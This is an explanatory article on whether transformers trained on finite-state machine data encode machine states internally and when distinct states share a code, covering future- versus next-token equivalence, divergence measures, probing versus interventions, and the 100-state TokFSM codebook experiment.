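# How transformers represent finite-state machines, and when different states share an internal code

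## What is a finite-state machine, and what would it mean for a transformer to represent one?

A finite-state machine is a process that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them as it emits or reads tokens, which are symbols from a fixed alphabet. A turnstile is one, with the states "locked" and "unlocked" and the tokens "coin" and "push", and so are the rules of many board games. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Researchers sometimes train small transformers on sequences produced by a finite-state machine, so the network receives only the tokens, not the states. Do its internal activations come to encode the states anyway, and can two different states share the same internal code?

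These machines make a convenient test because the experimenter writes them, and so knows the correct state at every position and the probabilities that a perfect predictor would output. Nobody can list the states behind a page of English. Interest in shared codes goes back to a 2023 experiment with a 100-state machine, in which states that shared a code tended to have similar next-token predictions. Judging that result requires knowing when two states count as the same for prediction. There are two reasonable definitions, and they group the states differently.

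### States, transitions and probabilities

In its simplest form, a finite-state machine consists of a set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$ and a transition function $\delta$, which takes the current state and a token and returns the next state: $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition, and its simplest example is a parity counter. The counter's tokens are "toggle" and "do nothing", and its state is a single bit that records whether the number of toggles so far is odd or even.

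Adding a start state and a set of accepting states to the machine makes it a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts or rejects each string. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses such automata to describe street maps and board games. Every state is accepting except one reject state, which the machine cannot leave, so a sequence of moves is valid as long as it never breaks a rule.

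A hidden Markov model adds chance to a finite-state machine. Its transitions are random, and an observer cannot see its state. *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) defines the kind that matters here by a finite set of states, a finite alphabet and a matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each token $x$. The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Multiplying the entries along a path gives the joint probability of a string and that path, and summing over paths gives the probability of the string.

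An observer of a hidden Markov model has to infer the state from the tokens. Her probabilities over the states form a row vector $\eta$, her belief state, and Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule by which she should update it on seeing a token $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

In words: pass the probabilities through the transitions that are compatible with $x$, then rescale them so that they sum to 1.

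*Computational Mechanics*, a theoretical treatment of optimal prediction, notes that automata theorists call a machine "deterministic" if the current state and the next token together fix the next state. The term can be confusing because the token itself may be perfectly random. Travers and Crutchfield use the clearer word "unifilar" for the same property.

### A five-state example

The machine below is small enough to work through by hand.

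| State | Emits | Moves to |
|---|---|---|
| A | x with probability 1/2 | C |
| A | y with probability 1/2 | C' |
| C | x always | B |
| C' | x always | B |
| B | x or y, probability 1/2 each | D |
| D | y always | A |

The machine's output repeats a four-token pattern of a token chosen by coin toss, an x, another token chosen by coin toss, and a y. The machine is deterministic in the automata-theory sense, because the current state and the token together determine the next state. Both of B's tokens lead to D, which the definition allows. In the long run, the machine spends a quarter of its time in each of A, B and D, and an eighth in each of C and C'.

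Suppose an observer starts from those proportions and reads three y's in a row. The first y can't have come from C or C', and updating on it gives A probability 1/2 and C' and D 1/4 each. After the second y, A and C' have probability 1/2 each. Of those two, only A can emit y, so after the third y the machine must be in C'. Each later token determines the next state, so the observer always knows the state from then on.

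C and C' both emit x with certainty and then move to B. From either state, a continuation that starts with y therefore has probability zero, and for any string $v$, "x followed by $v$" has the same probability as B emitting $v$. So C and C' are *future-equivalent*, meaning they give the same probability to every continuation of every length. They differ only in how the machine reached them, by emitting x for C and y for C'.

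A and B, by contrast, each emit x or y with probability 1/2. This makes them *next-token equivalent*, meaning that their next-token distributions are identical. But the second token is always x from A and always y from B, so the string xx has probability 1/2 from A and 0 from B.

### Grouping by the next token and by the whole future

Grouping the five states by next-token distribution gives three classes: {A, B}, {C, C'} and {D}. Grouping them by their whole future gives four, because A and B fall into separate classes. *Computational Mechanics* describes how to get from the first grouping to the second by splitting the classes according to the distribution of the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on until no class splits further. Two tokens are enough in this example, but Travers and Crutchfield note that some processes have finitely many next-token classes and infinitely many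 whole-future classes.

Each field has its own theorem about the fine grouping. For accepted strings, it is the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever suffix you append to both, the results are either both in the language or both outside it. A finite automaton can recognise the language exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest automaton that does so has one state per class. For any two of its states, some suffix leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other. For A and B, xx is such a suffix. No suffix distinguishes C from C', so the smallest automaton for the example merges them and has four states, plus a reject state for illegal strings.

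A distinguishing suffix can be very long. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which play continues until the grid is full and a move is legal whenever its column has room. Two different boards can permit the same moves for many turns. On a grid with 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each of the seven columns probability 1/7 predicts only legal moves in more than 99% of states, even though it contains no information about the board.

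Myhill–Nerode ignores probabilities, which are what the network is trained to output. If we change the example so that C' leads to a new state B', which emits x with probability 0.9 and y with probability 0.1 before moving to D, the same strings are possible as before. Myhill–Nerode therefore still groups C and C' together, although they now give different probabilities for the token after next. The *next-token partition*, which groups states by which next tokens they allow, regardless of their probabilities, also groups B and B' together.

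When probabilities matter, the corresponding notion is the causal state. *Computational Mechanics* defines a causal state as a class of histories, where two histories belong to the same class if each possible future has the same probability after either one. Travers and Crutchfield prove that, for finite machines, these classes are equivalent to the machine's states if the machine is unifilar, every state can reach every other, and no two states are future-equivalent. The five-state machine fails only the last condition, which it meets once C and C' are merged.

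Two theorems in *Computational Mechanics* explain why anyone should care about this particular grouping. Causal states predict the future as well as the complete history does, and no other grouping that predicts equally well needs less memory. The measure of memory is the entropy, in bits, of the class that the machine is in:

| Grouping | Classes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, C', D | 2.25 bits |
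| Whole future | A, B, {C, C'}, D | 2 bits |
| Next token | {A, B}, {C, C'}, D | 1.5 bits |

Merging C with C' saves a quarter of a bit without making prediction worse. Merging A with B saves another half bit, and whether it makes prediction worse depends on the task. The resulting three-class grouping is just as good for predicting one token from the current class, but *Computational Mechanics* states that causal states are optimal only "for the hardest job", predicting futures of all lengths.

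But suppose that a predictor carries only the class label from one token to the next. With the four whole-future classes, its uncertainty averages half a bit per token, because it is one bit at each coin toss and zero at each fixed token. If we merge A with B, the label after each toss no longer determines whether the fixed x or the fixed y comes next. The average rises to one bit per token, which is no better than for a predictor that ignores the sequence.

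### The parts of a transformer that matter

A transformer is not a predictor of that kind because of how it moves information around. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position. The result starts the *residual stream*, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention computes a weighted mix of vectors from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the stream. Only attention moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final map called the unembedding turns the stream at each position into one score per possible token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one position.

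In a recurrent network, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a hidden state passes from each position to the next, $h_t = g(h_{t-1}; u_t)$, much as a finite-state machine's state does. A transformer lacks this recurrence and instead processes a context that may run to thousands of tokens with a fixed stack of layers, perhaps as few as six.

The last layer's output at a given position is used only for that position's next-token prediction, so the vectors for A and B could be identical there and the prediction would still be right. At the next position the network does need to distinguish C from D, but attention can supply the difference from earlier tokens, or from lower layers where A and B are still distinct. Shai and colleagues likewise point out that the distinction between belief states with equal next-token predictions can disappear before the unembedding. A claim that two states share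 a code therefore means little unless it specifies the layer and position.

### Reading a state out, and showing that the network uses it

Researchers usually look for information in activations with a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from them. Shai and colleagues, for instance, fit a linear map $b \approx Wa + c$ from an activation $a$ to the belief state $b$ that an ideal observer would hold at that point. If the map is accurate on inputs it was not fitted to, the belief state can be read linearly from the activations.

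A network can contain information without using it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, points out that the probe is a separate model, so its success leaves open whether the original network uses the same information. In the five-state machine, for example, the latest token is x when the machine is in C and y when it is in C'. The residual stream at each position begins as the embedding of the latest token. Given that the machine is in one of these two states, a linear probe on the embedding can therefore tell which, even in a network with random weights, although no correct prediction depends on the difference.

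Experiments with recurrent networks in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) suggest that trained networks also encode properties incidentally, without relying on them for the task. When the experimenters shrank the network, its accuracy on the task held steady while the probe's accuracy fell, so spare capacity seems to be part of the explanation. A powerful probe may also memorise the labels. Researchers guard against that with control tasks, which assign random labels to word types, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. If a probe scores well on those labels too, its results reveal little about the network.

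An *intervention* directly tests whether a model uses a piece of information. The researcher changes an activation in the middle of a run, for example by deleting a direction from it (ablation) or replacing it with the activation from another run (activation patching), and observes the effect on the output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did both with two-layer transformers that predict nested brackets. Probes could recover each position's nesting depth, but on the harder versions of the task, removing the directions that the depth probe had found did not reduce accuracy on long-distance bracket pairs. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut that accuracy by about 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.014 for blocking a random link. Patching located the relevant step in the second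 layer's attention, since clean activations restored none of the corrupted runs when inserted before it and all of them when inserted after it.

Even so, an ablation that changes nothing is evidence about only one place in the network and one measure of output, so it does not show that the network never uses depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors from which attention computes its weights, they found that the decoded directions did help to steer attention towards the right bracket.

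A probe can also miss information that the model uses. In transformers that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that changed the model's answer when swapped, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a linear probe could easily read the count from activations at the same image patches, but swapping them did not change the answer.

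### What "sharing a code" might mean

In some models, "sharing a code" has an exact meaning. A codebook model, the kind in the 2023 experiment, must replace its activation with vectors from a fixed list. If it replaces each activation with a single vector, two states share a code when the model selects the same vector for both, which one can check by looking up the selections. Everything downstream of that point then receives the same vector for both states.

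An ordinary transformer has no list of states. Many input histories lead the machine to the same state, and each produces a slightly different activation in the transformer. A state therefore corresponds to a cloud of points in activation space, and two states share a code to the extent that their clouds overlap. The overlap depends on the layer and on the probe or distance measure, since clouds that overlap in one projection may be far apart in another.

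One can also define sharing by interchangeability instead of geometry. To test this, one takes the activation from a run in which the machine is in A, inserts it at the same position of a run in which the machine is in B, and checks whether any prediction changes. Swapping C and C' should leave an ideal predictor's outputs unchanged at every later position. For A and B, the result depends on the layer at which one swaps and how far ahead one checks. A swap at the last layer should change nothing. A swap at a lower layer may leave the next-token prediction at one half each but shift the prediction at the following position from y towards x, if later positions get the state from the swapped activation. So C and C' can be interchangeable even if their activations form two clearly separate clouds. A and B can also have activations that coincide at the last layer but fail the swap a layer or two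 below it.

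## How is the similarity of two next-token predictions measured?

In the five-state machine, any two states have next-token distributions that are either identical or obviously different. Exact ties are rare in a larger random machine or a trained network, so calling two states' predictions "similar" requires a measure of how far apart their distributions are. Researchers use several measures, which sometimes rank the same pairs of states differently.

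### Four distances and a yes-or-no test

Let $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ be the probabilities that two states give to token $t$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log_2 \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average number of bits a predictor loses by using $Q$ when the tokens come from $P$. The cross-entropy loss used to train language models equals the entropy of the source, which no model can reduce, plus the KL divergence from the source to the model.

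KL divergence depends on the direction. From C to A it is 1 bit, because C always produces x and A gives x probability 1/2. From A to C it is infinite, because half of A's tokens are y and C gives y probability zero. Between C and D it is infinite in both directions.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

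The JSD is symmetric and always lies between 0 and 1 bit. Suppose a fair coin picks one of two states, and that state emits a token. The JSD is the average information the token gives about which state was picked. For A and C, the average distribution gives x probability 3/4 and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Subtracting the mean entropy of A and C, which is 0.5 bits, leaves 0.311 bits. If the two states are C and D, the token always identifies the state, so their JSD is 1 bit, while for A and B it gives no information, so their JSD is 0.

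Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_t |P(t) - Q(t)|$$

In the same guessing game, the best possible guesser names the right state with probability $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, which is $3/4$ for A and C.

Hellinger distance starts from the overlap between the distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no token in common:

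$$H(P, Q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_t \sqrt{P(t)\,Q(t)}}$$

The Hellinger distance is more sensitive than total variation to a token that is rare in one state and impossible in the other. For example, if one state always emits x and the other emits x 99% of the time and y 1% of the time, the total variation is 0.01 and the Hellinger distance is about 0.07.

The coarsest comparison is whether two states allow the same next tokens, which is the basis of the next-token partition. The table shows all of these measures for the five-state machine, and for B and the state B' from the modified machine. B' emits x with probability 0.9 and y with probability 0.1.

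| Pair | KL, first to second | KL, second to first | JSD | Total variation | Hellinger | Same allowed tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| C, C' | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B, B' | 0.737 | 0.531 | 0.147 | 0.4 | 0.325 | yes |
| A, C | infinite | 1 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.541 | no |
| C, D | infinite | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

JSD, total variation and Hellinger distance rank these pairs in the same order, but the order can differ for other pairs. For example, a state that always emits x and one that emits x 70% of the time have a total variation of 0.3 and a JSD of 0.169 bits, so they are closer together than B and B' by total variation but further apart by JSD.

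### Looking further than one token

All of these measures give zero for A and B, as would any other measure of the difference between their next-token predictions alone. Over two tokens, their JSD is 1 bit because the second token is always x from A and always y from B, so the two states share no continuations. The JSD between C and C', which are future-equivalent, is zero for continuations of every length.

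Lengthening the continuation never reduces the JSD, because the longer string includes the shorter one. The JSD between A and C rises from 0.311 bits for one token to 0.5 for two and 0.656 for three.

A one-token comparison can also miss more when each state is written as several tokens. In the 100-state experiment from *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023), each state is a two-digit number and each digit is a token. If one state can move to 10, 21 or 32 and another can move to 11, 22 or 33, with equal probabilities, the next digit is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 in both cases. The one-token JSD is therefore zero, even though the two states have no successor in common.

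In principle, the next-token predictions along a continuation determine its probability, because the probability of a string is the product of its next-token probabilities. Vafa and colleagues prove a version of this for legality. If a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every valid sequence, it also allows exactly the legal continuations. This doesn't hold for models that are only nearly right, since small errors at single steps can add up along a continuation.

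One experiment tested a transformer trained on street directions from random walks through Manhattan. The model was given pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. It should accept the same continuations after both routes. It passed this test for 100% of states with one-token continuations and for 50% with full continuations.

Longer comparisons take more computation because an alphabet of $k$ tokens has $k^n$ strings of length $n$. Beyond a few tokens, researchers have to sample. Vafa and colleagues drew 30 continuations from the model for each pair of routes and counted any disagreement as a failure. Sampling can miss disagreements, so the model's true score could be lower than 50%.

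### Whose predictions, and compared with what?

A researcher can compare either the next-token distributions that the machine defines for two states or the ones that the model outputs when the machine is in those states. The two comparisons agree if the model is perfectly trained, but otherwise they can differ. If two states share a code late in the network, and little else distinguishes them from there on, the model's outputs for them will be similar whatever the machine's probabilities are. Similar outputs could therefore be a result of the shared code and not a reason for it. Similarity between the machine's distributions can't be a result of the code, because the experimenter sets those distributions before training.

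The machine has one next-token distribution per state, but the model produces a different one for each context that leads to that state. Suppose the correct probability of x in state A is 1/2, but a model gives it 0.9 in half of the contexts for that state and 0.1 in the other half. Averaging these outputs first gives 1/2, so the JSD from the correct distribution is 0. Computing the JSD in each context and then averaging gives 0.147 bits. Averaging the outputs first never gives a larger JSD than averaging afterwards, and it can hide errors that cancel out.

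A JSD is also hard to interpret without knowing what is typical for the machine. Across the ten pairs of different states in the five-state example, the mean one-token JSD is 0.387 bits, or 0.359 bits if the pairs are weighted by how often the machine visits their states. For two-token continuations, the unweighted mean is 0.6 bits. A value of 0.3 bits is therefore a little below average for one token and half the average for two. Tamkin and colleagues use random pairs of states as their baseline when they compare the predictions of states that share a code.

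### When does a token count as allowed?

In a finite-state machine, a token is allowed in a state if its probability there is above zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so by that definition a transformer allows every token in every state. Researchers therefore have to choose a probability cut-off for the transformer, and their choice affects the results.

Vafa and colleagues count a token as allowed if the model gives it a probability above $\epsilon = 0.01$. They also report results for the random-walk model at other values of $\epsilon$. Below, "same state" refers to the test with two routes to one state, and "different states" refers to a test of whether the model separates two states. The second test uses the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but illegal from the second. Its score is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after a route to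 the first state and rejects after a route to the second.

| $\epsilon$ | Same state | Different states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

(The 0.46 comes from a rerun with a standard error of 0.06, so it is consistent with the 50% above.)

With a very low threshold, the model accepts almost any next token after any route, so it treats routes to the same state alike, but also routes to most different states. A high threshold has the opposite effect, because ordinary variation in the model's probabilities pushes legal turns below the threshold after one route and not the other. No threshold in the table gives a perfect score on both tests, which supports the conclusion that the model hasn't fully recovered the map. But a report of only the same-state test could give the model a score anywhere from 16% to 99%, depending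 on the threshold.

Other acceptance rules also have problems. Accepting the model's $k$ most probable tokens fixes the number of allowed tokens in advance, but the number of legal turns varies between intersections. Another rule accepts the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches some level $p$, but the score then depends on $p$. The random-walk model scores 0.54 on the same-state test at $p = 0.99$ and 0.73 at $p = 0.999$.

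JSD needs no threshold, but it barely distinguishes a model that gives a forbidden token probability 0.001 from one that gives it zero. KL divergence between model outputs is instead too sensitive to very small probabilities. If a model gives the forbidden token probability $10^{-6}$ in both C and D, the KL divergence between its outputs is about 20 bits, and at $10^{-9}$ it is about 30. The JSD is within 0.0001 of 1 bit in both cases.

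### Normalised JSD

JSD can also measure the effect of an intervention. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes for the machine's current state with codes for another state, and checked whether the model's next-token distribution moved towards the distribution for that target state. Pairs of states start at different distances from each other, so they rescaled the results to set the gap before any intervention to 1:

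$$\text{normalised JSD} = \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(\text{output after intervention},\ \text{target})}{\mathrm{JSD}(\text{output before intervention},\ \text{target})}$$

A value of 1 means the output is no closer to the target than before, and 0 means it matches the target exactly. An output that moves away from the target can score above 1. Tamkin and colleagues average over 500 random state transitions.

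Normalised JSD isn't linear in probability. For example, suppose a model is in state C, which gives x probability 1, and the target is state A, which gives it 1/2. An intervention that moves the output to 3/4 has covered half the distance, but the normalised JSD drops from 1 to 0.16. A low value can therefore make an intervention look more complete than it was. Total variation, rescaled in the same way, would be 0.5.

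Normalisation also fails when two states, A and B, have the same next-token distribution. The gap between their predictions is zero, so the ratio is undefined, even if swapping A for B changes every later prediction. Such pairs need a comparison over longer continuations.

### Do similar predictions imply similar activations?

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two sets of predictions doesn't guarantee that the activations behind them are close. They compare the last layers of two models on the same inputs. At that layer, each model turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$. It also has an unembedding vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$, and assigns $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))$.

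If the two models' probabilities are exactly equal on all inputs, earlier theorems guarantee that an invertible linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's. The theorems assume "diversity", meaning that the vectors $f(x)$ span the whole space and that the differences between the vectors $g(y)$ do too. This requires more tokens than dimensions.

The guarantee fails when the predictions are close but not identical. To show this, Nielsen and colleagues start with a model whose inputs form clusters, each aligned most closely with one token's unembedding vector. They build a second model by shuffling the unembedding vectors among the tokens and moving each cluster along with its token. Both models give the same token the highest probability for every input, but the clusters have different neighbours. Lengthening the unembedding vectors raises the top token's probability in both models,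 until the other tokens have almost no probability and hardly affect the KL divergence. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

They also found shuffled clusters in image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. In one training run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1. The models were therefore equally good, but differed in their predictions as well as their representations.

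Closeness does constrain the representations if the measure gives enough weight to improbable tokens. The 2025 paper proves this for a distance based on the variance of differences in log-probability, under a stronger form of the diversity condition. A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler one, the root-mean-square distance between the models' logits (the scores before softmax, shifted to have mean zero). If every token's probability stays above some floor $\tau$ in both models, KL divergence limits this logit distance:

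$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau} \, d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

A weaker bound applies if only one of the two models has a floor. The floor can't exceed one divided by the number of tokens, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, the factor in front of the KL divergence is more than 20 million, which makes the bound useless in practice. Nielsen and colleagues prove that switching to JSD doesn't improve the dependence on $\tau$. The problem is particularly bad for finite-state machines with forbidden tokens, because a model's floor gets closer to zero as it learns the rules better.

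The effect can be large in trained networks. In one of their experiments, student networks learned to imitate a teacher that classified bird images. Students that minimised KL divergence classified the images about as accurately as the teacher, at 93% against 91%. But a linear probe for attributes such as crest colour scored 92% on the teacher's representations and 6% on these students' representations, where chance is about 3%. For students that matched the teacher's logits, the probe scored 72% to 75%. The researchers have not yet run the experiment on language models.

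Sharing a code concerns two states in one model, where the unembedding is the same for both. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the vectors that the unembedding reads in the two states. If the predictions are identical, then for every pair of tokens $y$ and $y'$

$$(f_A - f_B) \cdot (g(y) - g(y')) = 0$$

When the differences between unembedding vectors span the space, which is easy with a vocabulary of 50,000, this forces $f_A$ and $f_B$ to be equal. Small machines can have too few tokens to span the space. The transformer in Tamkin and colleagues' experiment has a residual stream with 128 dimensions, but its only tokens are the ten digits. Ten vectors have at most nine independent differences, so two states can differ in at least 119 dimensions without affecting the next-token prediction.

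Two states with nearly identical predictions can have different activations even in the dimensions that the unembedding reads. Suppose that both states almost always emit x, and the model gives y probability $10^{-4}$ in the first and $10^{-8}$ in the second. The JSD is about 0.00005 bits, but the gap between the logits of x and y is about 9 larger in the second state, so the activations must differ too. None of this applies directly to earlier layers, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the corresponding theory for those layers as an open problem.

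## What happens when a transformer trained on a 100-state machine must use discrete codes?

Tamkin and colleagues built their codebook models to make networks that people could interpret and steer. Their observation about shared codes takes up only a few paragraphs of an appendix.

### How a codebook works

A codebook is a list of vectors, called codes, that the network learns during training. It sits at the output of one component, either an MLP or an attention head (one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer). When the component produces an activation $a$, the codebook compares it with every code $c_i$ by cosine similarity:

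$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two vectors. The codebook selects the $k$ codes with the highest similarity and replaces $a$ with their sum.

For example, take the activation $(2, 1)$ and a codebook with the codes $(1, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Its similarities to the codes are 0.89, 0.45 and −0.32. The output is $(1, 0)$ if $k = 1$ and $(1, 3)$ if $k = 2$. With $k = 1$, the activation $(5, -1)$ also becomes $(1, 0)$, so the difference between the two activations is lost.

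Each component's output passes through its own codebook, and the network adds the resulting code to the residual stream. Two states that share a code in one codebook can still differ in the stream if other components contributed different codes or the latest token was different.

Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks into a trained transformer and continue training the whole network on the sum of two losses: the cross-entropy loss for predicting the next token, and the mean squared error between the codebook's input and its output. The second loss keeps the code vectors from growing without limit, which could happen because cosine similarity ignores length and would make training unstable. Its gradient changes the codes but not the activations. Letting it through to the activations damaged the network's performance.

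Choosing a code is hard to train with gradients because a small change in the activation usually leaves the choice unchanged, until at some point the choice switches abruptly. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which skips the selection step when passing gradients backwards. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) describes it as gradient copying in the vector-quantised autoencoder, an older model that selects the code nearest to the activation. In a codebook transformer, only the selected codes receive gradients, so a code that the network never selects cannot improve, and many codes stay unused.

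### The TokFSM data

The training data, called TokFSM, come from a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten randomly chosen successors, and the machine moves to each with probability 0.1. A training sequence contains up to 64 transitions. Each digit is a separate token, so the transformer reads the states 18, 00, 39 as 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9.

The transformer makes two kinds of prediction. After a complete state such as 40, it predicts the first digit of the next state. If that digit is 5, it then predicts the second digit, which depends on which of the fifties can follow 40. The combination "40, then 5" is a *state-plus-digit context*. The machine in the experiment has 686 of them, because each of its 100 states has ten successors, which start with 6.86 different digits on average. Counted digit by digit, TokFSM therefore has 786 states, made up of the 100 complete states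 and the 686 contexts.

TokFSM is easier than a hidden Markov model in one respect, because the current state is always visible in the last two complete digits. The network never has to infer the state from a long history. It only has to combine neighbouring tokens and keep track of which digits belong together. The experiment can show whether a network forms one representation for a pair of digits, but not whether it can track a state that isn't visible in the tokens.

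### How much the codebooks cost

The transformer has four layers, each with four attention heads, and a width of 128. Tamkin and colleagues trained several versions:

| Codebooks on | Codes selected, $k$ | Loss | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention | 1 | 1.18 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLPs | 1 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
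| Attention and MLPs | 4 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLPs | 16 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLPs | 128 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

An accuracy of 46% is close to the best possible. Even a perfect predictor would get only about 47%, because there is no way to predict which of ten equally likely successors will come next. The last column, which is more informative, gives the share of the model's generated transitions that the machine allows.

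All the results about states and shared codes come from the third row, where $k = 1$ in every codebook. This version is the easiest to interpret, because each component selects exactly one code at each position, but it is also the least accurate. More than a third of its transitions are illegal, compared with about 3% without codebooks. Some of the sharing could therefore come from a failure to learn the machine. Tamkin and colleagues did not report how sharing changes in the more accurate versions with larger $k$.

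Tamkin and colleagues also imposed the discreteness on the network. Their ablations, which used codebooks only on attention, indicate how much the network had to change. When they froze the original network and trained only the codebooks to reproduce its activations, valid transitions fell from 96.39% to 43.44%. Training the codebooks on the prediction loss as well, with the network still frozen, gave 58.48%. The original activations evidently did not fall into clusters that a list of codes could replace without loss. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method interprets a new network rather than the original one. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which builds on their idea, similarly criticises how much codebooks alter the standard architecture.

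### Codes for states and for state-plus-digit contexts

Each codebook in the $k = 1$ model has 10,000 codes, but most of them are "dead", meaning that the model never selected them on an evaluation set of 10,240 sequences. The numbers of active codes were:

| Layer | MLP | Attention heads (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 40–49 |
| 1 | 1,027 | 293–657 |
| 2 | 943 | 1,103–3,071 |
| 3 | 247 | 282–1,233 |

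In this architecture, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel on the same input. The layer 0 MLP therefore receives only the current token's embedding, which explains why it needs little more than one code for each of the ten digits. The layer 1 MLP is the first that can combine digits.

In the MLPs of layers 1, 2 and 3, Tamkin and colleagues found two families of codes. *State codes* activate on the second digit of a particular state. For instance, code 2543 in layer 2 activates on the 0 of state 40. *State-plus-digit codes* activate on a particular first digit after a particular state. Together, the two families correspond to more features than an MLP layer has output neurons (128), so the network can't have one neuron for each feature. Superposition is when a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

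To compare codes with neurons, Tamkin and colleagues treated each state code as a detector for its state. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it catches. For each state code, they searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. This comparison covers only single neurons, so it does not show how well a probe that reads all 128 neurons together would do.

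Some codes fit neither of the two families. Code 2527 in the MLP of layer 1 activates on the 9 whenever the last three digits are 4, 8, 9. These digits can be the end of a state followed by state 89, or state 48 followed by the first digit of the next state. Several attention heads have codes for all states with the same first digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states have unrelated successors. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that such codes may help later layers identify the state, or may serve no purpose. In both cases different states share a code because their recent digits match, so similar predictions can't be the only reason for sharing.

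### Replacing one state's codes with another's

Tamkin and colleagues replaced one state's codes with another's and used normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the output moved towards the second state's distribution. Replacing the state codes in the MLPs moved the output towards that distribution, and replacing the state-plus-digit codes in the MLPs made the two almost identical. The effect was much smaller when they changed the codes in a single MLP layer or in all the attention layers. Information about the state is therefore spread over several MLPs, so two states can share a code in one MLP while the network as a whole still distinguishes them.

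These swaps show that the MLP codes affect the next prediction, but codes that don't identify the state could have the same effect. Suppose a code in layer 3 activates whenever the next digit must be 9, whatever the state. Inserting it would move the prediction to 9, which is correct for any target context where the next digit must be 9. Distinguishing a code for the state from a code for the next digit would require checking the predictions after the 9 as well.

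Tamkin and colleagues also applied codebooks to language models with up to 410 million parameters. In a model trained on Wikipedia articles, 7.5% of generated texts mentioned football. Activating a football code in every attention head that had one raised this to 95%. But natural text has no list of true states, so TokFSM is their only dataset where we can check which states share a code.

### Code purity falls in the later layers

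In their blog post about the work, Tamkin and colleagues write that the model gives almost every state a separate code in the MLP codebook. The appendix of *Codebook Features* adds that several states or state-plus-digit contexts activate the same code "in many cases". Both statements can be true because the amount of sharing depends on the layer.

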